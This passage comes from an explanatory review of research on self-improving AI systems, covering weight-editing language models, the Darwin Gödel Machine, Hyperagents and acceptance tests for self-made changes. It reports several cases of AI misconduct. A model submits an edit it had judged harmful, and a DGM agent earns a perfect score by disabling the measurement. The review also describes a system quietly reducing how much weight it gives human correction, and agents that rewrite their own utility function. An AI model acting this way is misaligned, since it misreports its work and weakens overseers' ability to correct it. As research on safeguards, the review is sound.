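Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and one of its outputs described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of its 17 paired tests, yet the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and it withdrew them only at the end.

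The 9-billion-parameter model also mostly added noise to its weights, but it did worse because it submitted the edit. It had tested the changes only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not show a loss of accuracy. It concluded that the changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero, and every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit. These sessions did not include the final check on reserved problems, which would very probably have exposed the damage. It is unclear whether the model would then have withdrawn the edit, since it had already ignored its own unfavorable assessment.

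Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with scale, but this rests on only one complete session for each smaller model. The 27-billion-parameter model also failed to improve itself in the session where it had the same token limit as the others. Its edit helped on ten problems it had picked but not on a broader set of 30, so it withdrew the edit. It succeeded under a lower limit, which shortened each test and left time for more of them. Its clear difference from the smaller models is that it acted on its test results.

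### How far the edits go

Much of the gain in session 8 involves answers that ran until the token limit. The share of such answers fell 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose 6.6 points. Nearly all the practice answers that finished were already correct, so the edit probably helped the model finish and did little to help it solve harder problems. A higher token limit might also let some of these answers finish correctly, but it would use more compute. It would not fix the answers that loop, which made up 5.6% of the unedited model's total. In one example, that model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered.

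The edits also do not build on each other. Every session started from the original weights, and the sessions differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment is more accurately described as eight independent attempts with a choice of the best. The paper's abstract instead describes a model that keeps getting better over eight consecutive sessions, and its main graph shows accuracy rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The graph rises because each submitted edit replaced the previous one and the three happened to come in ascending order, which three different results would do by chance one time in six. With the same edits in the opposite order, the model would have got worse after its first session.

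Finally, the model changed its weights but not how it learns. The edit in session 8 came closest, because it changed how fast the model's short-term memory fades. But the procedure for finding edits stayed the same across sessions, and people had designed much of it. They wrote the task, advised the model to study its unfinished answers first and supplied a function for weakening a direction. The model chose which answers to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly to edit them. It edited a copy of itself while running on unchanged weights, unlike an agent discussed later that retrained the shared model it ran on. This arrangement is less self-referential than the self-referential weight matrix, though the model is a more powerful editor.

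Fan and colleagues nonetheless believe that self-rewriting is a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to produce a better one. They argue that developers keep training and use apart because training needs gradients, extra memory for the optimiser and its own pipeline. Self-rewriting needs only forward passes, as ordinary use does, and each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU. The improvement stays in the weights, so later answers need no extra computation. Each edit is also a short program that people can read and undo. A model could work with fixed weights, collect its failures and rewrite itself between tasks. The improved model could then do the same again. They expect stronger models to be better at this. They also want people to evaluate every new version for safety as well as skill, and to confirm it before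 use.

This is a good case for self-rewriting as an efficient way to fix certain faults, but calling it "necessary" goes too far. A system could also improve its successors through ordinary training, by writing better data, as SEAL does, or better training code. Fan and colleagues leave for future work an experiment in which the edited model runs the next session, which would test whether one round of self-rewriting can improve the next. Recursive self-improvement would require the edited model to find better edits than the original does, not just solve more mathematics problems.

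### An agent inside the training run

Another approach gives a language model control over more of the learning process while a network is still training. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) is the company doubleAI's own account of such a system. A coding agent monitors the network's internal state, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and can change the network's data, objective, update rule or architecture. It changes the architecture mainly by inserting small programs, called code layers, among the ordinary layers. Gradient descent trains everything else, including how much the network relies on each program.

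The argument for code layers is that gradient descent moves in small steps and often settles on shortcuts that work only for the training data, whereas a program applies the same rule to every input. In a test on classical algorithms such as sorting, a transformer solved problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. With code layers added during training, accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. However, textbooks describe these algorithms in detail, so an agent might write the right procedure largely from memory, which would make the result weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved. doubleAI also reports that layers added during training behave differently from the same layers put in at the start.

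In these experiments, the agent was separate from the network and took over part of the outer loop, a job that people normally do, so the network did not modify itself. In a final experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large open model, was both the agent and the network. It wrote a code layer that reads its own hidden states, which raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. doubleAI calls all these results early, and expects models to train and redesign themselves while people set only "the goal and the rules".

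## Open-ended search over systems that modify themselves

In the weight-editing sessions, every attempt started from the same model and worked on the same kind of mathematics, but open-ended learning needs changes that build on one another and a supply of new problems. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote *Backpropamine*, proposed a way to get both in *AI-GAs* (2019). An AI-generating algorithm is a fairly simple process that would produce general AI by learning nearly everything that engineers now design by hand. Later systems have tested parts of this plan with agents that rewrite their own code.

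### AI-generating algorithms

Most AI researchers invent one component at a time, such as a better memory or optimiser, and assume that someone will eventually combine the components into an intelligent machine. Clune doubts that this is the quickest route, because the components interact in complicated ways and many are still unknown. He points to computer vision, where researchers spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures by hand, until networks that learned the whole task began to outperform those detectors in about 2012. He expects learned designs to overtake hand-made ones in the design of AI too.

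An AI-generating algorithm searches for network architectures, learns the learning algorithms, and generates the environments in which agents learn. Self-modifying networks belong to the part that learns the learning algorithms. Clune treats plastic and neuromodulated connections as components that an outer loop can use to build a learner. He thinks neuromodulation could prevent forgetting, because some units could detect the current task and allow learning only in the part of the network that handles it. His group's ANML, which was compared with AutoHebb in the ranking tests, learned 600 tasks in a row over more than 9,000 steps of gradient descent.

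A learner in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn, however good its learning algorithm. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, delays this because the opponent keeps improving. But as Clune points out, no amount of self-play in Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. A limited range of tasks was also one reason AdA's novelty levelled off. Meta-learning has the same problem, because people choose the tasks the outer loop trains on. Clune wants an algorithm to generate the tasks as well, and he considers this the hardest and least studied part of the plan.

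### Generating the environments

POET, which Clune helped to build, does this on a small scale. Each of its environments is an obstacle course for a simulated robot, and a few numbers describe how hilly the course is, how wide its gaps are and how high its tree stumps are. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the robot. The program repeats four operations:

1. It trains each agent on its own course.
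2. When an agent does well enough, it copies that agent's course and changes the copy slightly.
3. It tests existing agents on the new course, and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them.
4. It copies the best of those agents to the new course, where the copy begins training.

Agents can also move between existing courses. In many cases, after an agent had stopped improving on its own course, an agent from another course eventually did much better there.

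POET describes each environment with a set of numbers, which limits what it can generate. It can make a course hillier, but it cannot add a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune and his colleagues therefore tried a more general way to generate environments, in which one neural network produces the training data for another. In a test with handwritten digits, the second network learned four times faster from generated images than from real ones, even though the generated images looked nothing like digits. That experiment had a fixed goal, so the outer loop could measure how much the data helped. Clune has some ideas for rewarding a generator that has no fixed goal, but he considers the question wide open.

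### Why the search keeps an archive

Clune argues that an obvious reward for an environment, the intelligence of the agents it produces, often gives the search no guidance. Nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those that do best on an IQ test, because they would all fail it equally.

Selecting for the highest score can also lead a search away from its goal. Suppose a robot scores better the closer it finishes to a goal on the far side of a wall. A robot that drives straight at the wall stops 1 metre from the goal. The only gap in the wall is 6 metres from the goal, so a robot that drives to the gap scores much worse. Yet it needs only one more change, a turn after the gap, to reach the goal. A search that keeps only the best scorer discards this robot and stays stuck at the wall. Researchers call the robot at the gap a stepping stone. Clune's example is the microwave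 oven, which came out of research on radar and would not have come from rewarding engineers for heating food faster.

Nobody can tell in advance which poor performers will turn out to matter, so the search keeps an archive of varied solutions and builds on many of them. One method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible designs into types and keeps the best of each, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If varying a design of one type produces a design of another type that outperforms the current best there, the new design replaces it.

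Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, give a more general reason for keeping variety. Optimisation moves similar designs towards the same optimum, so a population becomes more uniform as it improves. A system that can maintain only one dominant type keeps no record of the types it found before. It may still move from one type to another, but it has no lasting tendency to favour new types over old ones. This also applies to a single self-modifying network, because each change overwrites the previous version. Kirsch and Schmidhuber avoided the problem by having an outside program store copies.

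### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) combines an archive with agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead runs tests to see whether its changes help.

Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the prompts, the tools and the steps the agent follows. The code changes but the model's weights stay frozen, so the DGM is not a self-modifying network, though it accumulates changes in a way that most self-modifying networks do not.

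The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

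An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its working children. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and has nine working children, while another solves 30% and has none. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is more than twice as likely to be picked.

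The DGM ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, close to the 51.0% that the best verified open-source agent achieved on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had acquired tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and they made several attempts at a task and chose among them. Two changes in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, so the search did use stepping stones of the kind Clune describes.

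The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed one element at a time. The Polyglot figures are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

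The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change could damage the only agent left to make the next change. Self-modification mattered less, since more than half of the gain on each benchmark remained when the unmodified original agent made every change. There is some direct evidence that agents became better at modifying agents, since 51.3% of the children in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

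These comparisons are not quite even, because the full DGM's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. The SWE-bench result also comes from a single run. The Polyglot result is better supported, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

It is less clear how general the improvements are. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the best SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot gains are too small to support this. In a side experiment on a different fault, one agent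 earned a perfect score by disabling the measurement instead of fixing the fault.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM cannot change the step that proposes improvements, because people wrote its instructions. The design also assumes that an agent which gets better at the benchmark gets better at modifying itself. The assumption is reasonable for coding, since self-modification is a coding task, but learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

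*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs the task and another that modifies hyperagents. Because the modifying part belongs to the program, it can also rewrite itself. The language model is again frozen, and the archive works much as before.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM, reaching 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more interesting tests were outside coding. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot has to walk forward, but in the final test it has to raise its body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs, each of 100 rounds.

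| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed modifying part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The hyperagents beat every other automatic method except the version of the DGM that researchers had adapted to the tasks, and their difference from that version was not statistically significant. This means the system did for itself roughly what the researchers had done by hand.

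The rise from zero to 0.710 on paper decisions overstates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Much of the rise therefore came from learning to answer in the required format. The versions that stayed at zero usually failed for the same reason, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they could have judged papers.

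Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement procedure had itself improved. They froze modifying parts that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, then had them build agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the evolved modifying parts produced agents that scored 0.630, while the original modifying part typically produced agents that scored zero. Transferring the modifying part alone gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for the task-solving part alone, so nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying part. The evolved versions had written a tool for tracking scores and a memory for lessons. In one memory entry, they recorded that a change had raised the share of accepted papers to 94% and cut accuracy from 61% to 52%, and the next version corrected the change.

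This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn to improve itself more effectively and carry that skill to a new task. It resembles the middle level of learning that *Backpropamine* proposed, though the learning takes place in program code instead of weights. But when the researchers ran the search for 200 rounds with the modifying part free to change, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those without one reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience helped them early on but did not clearly raise their final score. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

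### Bounded by the benchmark

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, an earlier system with an editable improvement procedure, as "fully open-ended" because every part of the agent can be changed. But an agent that can change all of its own code may still stop producing anything new.

Under the Hughes definition, the artifacts would be the successive agents in the archive. They are probably learnable, since each agent is an edited copy of its parent, and an observer who has read the earlier versions should find the later ones easier to predict. Their novelty is more doubtful, because nobody measured an observer's prediction errors and the searches lasted only 80 to 200 rounds. An expert might not have found the inventions very surprising, because the DGM paper lists memory and self-reflection among the usual components of agents designed by hand.

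In the long run, the fixed benchmark limits what the search can find. Once the agents solve all the tasks, changes to their code can't raise their scores, so selection can't favor a more inventive agent over a merely different one. The DGM even bars agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. The DGM and Hyperagents may qualify for the length of their runs, but there is no evidence that they would for much longer.

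Both papers name the fixed set of tasks as a limitation and suggest evolving tasks along with agents, as POET did with obstacle courses. None of these systems carries out all of Clune's plan. POET generates environments, but its agents learn by a procedure that people chose. The DGM and Hyperagents change the agent's design, but they generate no new tasks and do not change the underlying network's learning algorithm.

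Removing the benchmark from the loop creates a different problem, because an agent without a measure that covers everything people care about can get better at one thing and worse at another without detecting it. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent tried to improve itself towards a broadly stated goal without seeing benchmark scores. It changed only the code around its model. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 65.2% to 73.2%, but its score on a test of factual knowledge fell. When the goal was to improve its knowledge, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell to 53.0%.

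The agent might instead learn to build its own measure. According to *EvalResearchBench* (2026), recent work on automated improvement has relied on evaluations that people supplied. In the benchmark's tests of evaluators designed by models, none was the best in every domain. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), evolves agents together with their evaluators. The difficulty of evaluation goes back at least to the 1980s, when the program EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules (Ren, Chen and colleagues, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

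Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the wider field that classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They class nearly all the papers as bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and has no fixed external anchor. Hyperagents are close to the border between the two, because they change the machinery but keep the anchor. Chen and colleagues also find that self-improvement works best where results can be checked most reliably, as with formal proofs, and worst where a model judges itself.

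Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) assess the strength of the evidence in a second survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. This fits the hyperagents' results, where the improvement procedure got better but the final scores hardly differed.

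The count by Chen and colleagues is approximate because keyword rules and a single annotator sorted the papers. Chen and colleagues also warn that outsiders know about work inside leading AI companies only from what those companies publish, so the survey may be missing the most advanced systems.

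## Tests for deciding whether to accept a self-made change

Any system that changes itself needs an acceptance test, a way to decide whether to keep or undo a change. The Darwin Gödel Machine used benchmark scores, and the language model that edited its own weights used paired tests. Both measure performance on present tasks, but a change to how a system learns may help or do harm only much later. Researchers have proposed tests that try to account for these delayed effects using proof, long-run reward or statistics.

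### Proof

The most demanding test is a proof that the change will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself. The programmer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the environment, the cost of each operation and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, for example the expected total reward from the present time $t$ to the end of the machine's life, $T$:

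$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

The searcher generates rewrites of the program together with proofs, until one of the proofs ends in this statement:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is and keep searching})$$

Once the machine proves that a rewrite would raise its expected reward, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. It does not have to calculate the expected reward with or without the rewrite. Suppose a routine would use 1 million steps over the machine's remaining run time, and a version twice as fast takes 1,000 steps to install. The rewrite saves a net 499,000 steps. If the axioms imply that spare steps raise the expected reward, this saving is enough for a proof, however large the reward is.

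Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite adopted in this way is globally optimal in a particular sense, because the right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the machine might find if it kept searching. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but further search would probably find a better one and raise it to 120. The inequality is then false, and the machine should wait. A proof also covers how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, so a single test covers learning, learning to learn and every higher level.

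The rewrite is optimal only relative to the given utility function and the axioms and proof searcher the machine started with. It does not necessarily lead to open-ended learning. For example, if a task rewards repeating one action as fast as possible, the best rewrite may be one that deletes the proof searcher.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because people could not prove the value of those rewrites either. The time the search takes is a more practical problem. The original searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 16 possible instructions, a particular program of 50 instructions gets about one part in $10^{60}$. Schmidhuber's theorem about the searcher's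 speed leaves out this factor because it is constant. The machine could in principle rewrite the searcher to remove the slowdown, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

The axioms are a further obstacle for a neural network. To prove that new weights will earn more reward over a lifetime, the machine needs axioms that accurately describe its environment, or at least the probabilities involved. Nobody has such a description of the questions people will ask a chatbot next year, and a faster theorem prover would not supply one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that although formal reasoning can handle uncertainty, the required model and proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

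### Track record

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group judged changes by the reward that followed them. Their success-story algorithm is for an agent that has a single life, never starts again and can modify the way it modifies itself. At times that the agent's own program chooses, the algorithm calculates the reward per step since each surviving change. These rates must increase from each change to the next, starting from the average over the whole life. If $R(t)$ is the total reward so far and the surviving changes happened at times $v_1 < \dots < v_k$, the condition is

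$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \cdots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}$$

If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose an agent made change A at step 100, when its total reward was 10, and change B at step 200, when the total was 30. At step 300 the total is 45. Its average reward per step is 0.15 since the start (45/300), 0.175 since A (35/200) and 0.15 since B (15/100). The algorithm undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. It keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the rate since the start. If the total at step 300 had been 60, the rates would have been 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and the algorithm would have kept both changes.

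Because the rate since change A includes everything that happened after the later change B, A gets credit for making B possible. This makes sense for an agent that learns to learn, since an early change may be useful only as preparation for later ones. But the test also keeps a useless change if a good one happens to follow it.

The algorithm can also keep a useless change by chance. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 at every step and has collected 10 after 100 steps. It then makes a change that has no effect, and the next check comes 20 steps later. The algorithm keeps the change if the agent receives at least 3 rewards in those 20 steps, which happens 32% of the time. Later checks may still remove the change, because the algorithm keeps recalculating the reward rates.

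Waiting longer to judge a change does not help when the environment changes. Suppose an agent has earned a reward of 0.2 per step for 100 steps, and then rewards become harder to earn. The agent modifies itself and earns 0.1 per step, instead of the 0.05 it would have earned without the change. At step 200, it has averaged 0.15 over its whole life but only 0.1 since the change, so the algorithm undoes the change and halves the agent's reward. If rewards had become easier to earn, the algorithm would keep a harmful change for the same reason. The agent has only one life, so it cannot find out what it would have earned otherwise.

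According to Schmidhuber, agents with this algorithm solved a task in a partly hidden environment with far more possible states than most in the literature of the time. But he considers the algorithm much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, because it only measures how useful past changes have been. The algorithm also lets a bad change run before removing it, and Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version does not recover the resources already used or the opportunities missed.

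### Statistical tests with a limited error budget

A system can test a change before adopting it. Wu and colleagues freeze the current version and the candidate, run a paired test of the two on fresh examples, and accept the candidate only if its lead is too large to attribute to chance.

The difficulty is that a self-improving system runs many such tests. If each has a 5% chance of letting a useless change through, 40 independent tests of useless changes will let through at least one 87% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget $\delta$ for the system's whole history and give test number $k$ a share of it, for example

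$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.05, the allowed error is 0.025 for the first test and about 0.00045 for the tenth, and the total across all tests never exceeds 0.05. If each test is valid, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the system ever accepts is a real improvement.

This takes a lot of data. By the formula for the simplest version of the test, about 59,000 fresh examples are enough to give an improvement of two percentage points a 90% chance of passing if it is the first candidate, and about 92,000 if it is the tenth. More refined tests can use fewer, but accepting changes on too little evidence is risky. In one experiment, a program for numerical integration went through 40 rounds of proposed changes to its settings. When it accepted changes after a quick comparison on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that brought no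 improvement. Wu and colleagues also tried their full procedure on an image classifier, where it accepted one change and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure can run inside a training loop, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs.

The guarantee is narrower than the Gödel machine's. It covers a fixed measure of performance on a fixed distribution of examples, but not the change's effect on later learning. The system must also be unable to alter the program that runs the tests, draws the examples and tracks the error budget.

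### How much a system can learn from finite data

A change can pass a test of present performance and still leave the system less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when a self-modifying system keeps a basic guarantee from learning theory, which is that some finite number of examples is enough to come close to the best model available to the system, whatever the data are like.

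The answer depends on the capacity of the models. A common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, a family of rules might label a number $x$ "yes" when a polynomial in $x$ is positive and "no" otherwise. Straight lines can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points "yes, no, yes" because a line crosses zero at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. Polynomials of degree $k$ cross zero at most $k$ times and have a VC dimension of $k+1$.

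With capacity $K$ and $m$ examples, the gap between a model's error on those examples and its true error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The table sets $c$ to 1 for illustration and $\delta$ to 0.05.

| Capacity | Largest gap with 10,000 examples | Examples that guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 5,200 |
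| 100 | 0.10 | 41,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 401,200 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 4,001,200 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last row guarantees nothing for a system with 10,000 examples.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if all the versions the system can turn itself into, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A family that contains a single model has a capacity of zero, but a system that chooses among infinitely many such families after seeing the data can fit anything. Their proof therefore places all the versions inside one larger family of limited capacity, fixed in advance.

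A change that looks like an improvement can break this condition. Suppose a system has 20 examples and a straight line that gets 15 of them right. It switches to polynomials of degree 19 and gets all 20 right. If its utility is its score on the data it has, the change is provably an improvement. But such a polynomial could have matched any 20 labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, so the perfect score is no evidence that the system will get the next example right. If the system does this again whenever new data arrive, its capacity grows with the data, and no number of examples is enough to ensure that it generalizes. Requiring a proof doesn't prevent this, because the agents in this model only have to prove an immediate gain, whereas the Gödel machine has to consider its whole future.

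### The two gates and their evidence

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose that a system accept a change only if it passes two gates. The new model must belong to a family whose capacity is at most $K(m)$, a limit that depends on the amount of data. And its error on separate validation examples, $\hat R_V$, must fall by a clear margin:

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

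Each measured error may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_V$. In the worst case, the old model looks worse than it is and the new one looks better, so the rule subtracts $\varepsilon_V$ twice from the measured improvement. It accepts the change only if at least $\tau$ remains, which ensures a true improvement of at least $\tau$. For example, if $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the rule replaces a model with a measured error of 0.30 only if the new model's measured error is 0.25 or less.

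These gates also limit how many changes a system can make. If its true error starts at 0.30, the best model within the capacity limit has an error of 0.10, and each accepted change lowers the error by at least 0.01, the system can accept at most 20 changes. To keep improving on harder problems, it needs a higher capacity limit. Wang and colleagues suggest raising $K(m)$ in proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a system with 100 times as much data could have 10 times the capacity.

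In the researchers' main experiment, a simple classifier with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples could keep raising the degree of its polynomials. One version used both gates, and the other accepted any increase in capacity that did not worsen its training loss. The gated version ended with a test error of 0.350, and the ungated version with 0.409. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so even a perfect rule would have a test error of about 0.35.

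This supports careful acceptance tests in general more than a limit on capacity, because the ungated version also lacked the validation test. The capacity gate may never have rejected anything, since the highest degree allowed was 30 and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has a capacity of 31, which was the limit. The validation gate used a constant of 0.1 in the formula for $\varepsilon_V$. With a constant of 1, as in the table above, the error would have had to fall by about 1.5, and no change could have passed.

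### Whether the theorem applies to large networks

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible kind of data. Large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee. Engineers commonly train ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, on about 1.3 million photographs. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a network's capacity from the number of weights times its logarithm, which here exceeds 400 million. With that estimate, the formula's upper limit on the gap between training error and true error is about 18. Any limit above 1 is meaningless, yet the network recognises new photographs well.

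Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may generalise, but a system that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk that no favourable tendency of training can offset. Their evidence is the polynomial experiment, which is very different from a large network. A system that loses the guarantee may also still learn from the data it actually meets. Some of their proofs that self-modification destroys learnability assume a system that values extra capacity for its own sake, which few designers would build.

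The condition, read strictly, is also too easy to meet. Every real system stays within some capacity limit because computer memory is finite. For example, a model stored in 8 billion bits cannot have a capacity above 8 billion. The size of the limit relative to the available data is what matters in practice.

The test that Wu and colleagues propose examines one frozen candidate on examples that played no part in producing it, so it works equally well whatever the network's capacity. Each test needs fresh examples, whereas the two gates can reuse the same validation set. For a large network with plenty of new data, fresh tests are more practical. A limit on capacity makes most sense for a small system that must reuse the little data it has.

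### Feedback that stops having an effect

The same researchers apply this concern to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). Developers make models safer largely by training them on human feedback. Like any other learning signal, this feedback works only as long as the system can learn from it. A system that can change how it represents the world, how it updates itself or which changes it accepts could lose the ability to learn from feedback while behaving well in every test.

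Suppose a system learns from two signals, task reward and human correction, each weighted 1. If correction tends to lower its reward, a search for higher reward may favour changes that reduce the weight on correction. At a weight of 0.01, a lesson that used to take 10 corrections takes roughly 1,000. This can happen without hostility or deception. The system still runs its updates and improves at its task, so an inspector who looked only at its behaviour would see nothing wrong.

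Wang and colleagues want an acceptance test to measure teachability, the ability to absorb later corrections. A tester could give the modified system a fixed set of corrections, measure how much its behaviour changes on related cases, and reject any modification that leaves that change below a set minimum. They also suggest reserving some of the system's capacity for corrections, where ordinary optimisation can't alter it. The system must not be able to rewrite the test, or it could optimise the test as well.

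An experiment by Wang and colleagues, which they present as a toy illustration, gives only slight support to the idea. They trained one classifier for a fixed number of updates and another for more than twice as many. Accuracy on ordinary test data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After an identical set of corrections, accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points for the classifier that stopped early and 0.44 for the other. The spread of the results was 0.39 and 0.33 points, several times the 0.06-point difference between the gains. The classifiers also did not modify themselves.

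### Whether an agent would change its own goals

All these tests rely on a given measure of success, which a system with full access to itself could also change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it has reason to type that command depends on how it evaluates the future.

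Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per game if it keeps playing, but after the change it would stop trying to win and its reward would fall to 0.

| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function, foreseeing how it would then behave | 0.6 | 0 |
| By whatever utility function it will have | 0.6 | 1 |
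| By its present utility function, assuming it would behave as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the agent in the top row has reason to leave its goal alone. The agent in the middle row will change its goal, and the one in the bottom row is indifferent and might change its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

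The Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later showed that every optimal way for such an agent to act, not just some, leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified. Designers therefore don't need to punish self-modification, and doing so would also rule out harmless changes such as faster code.

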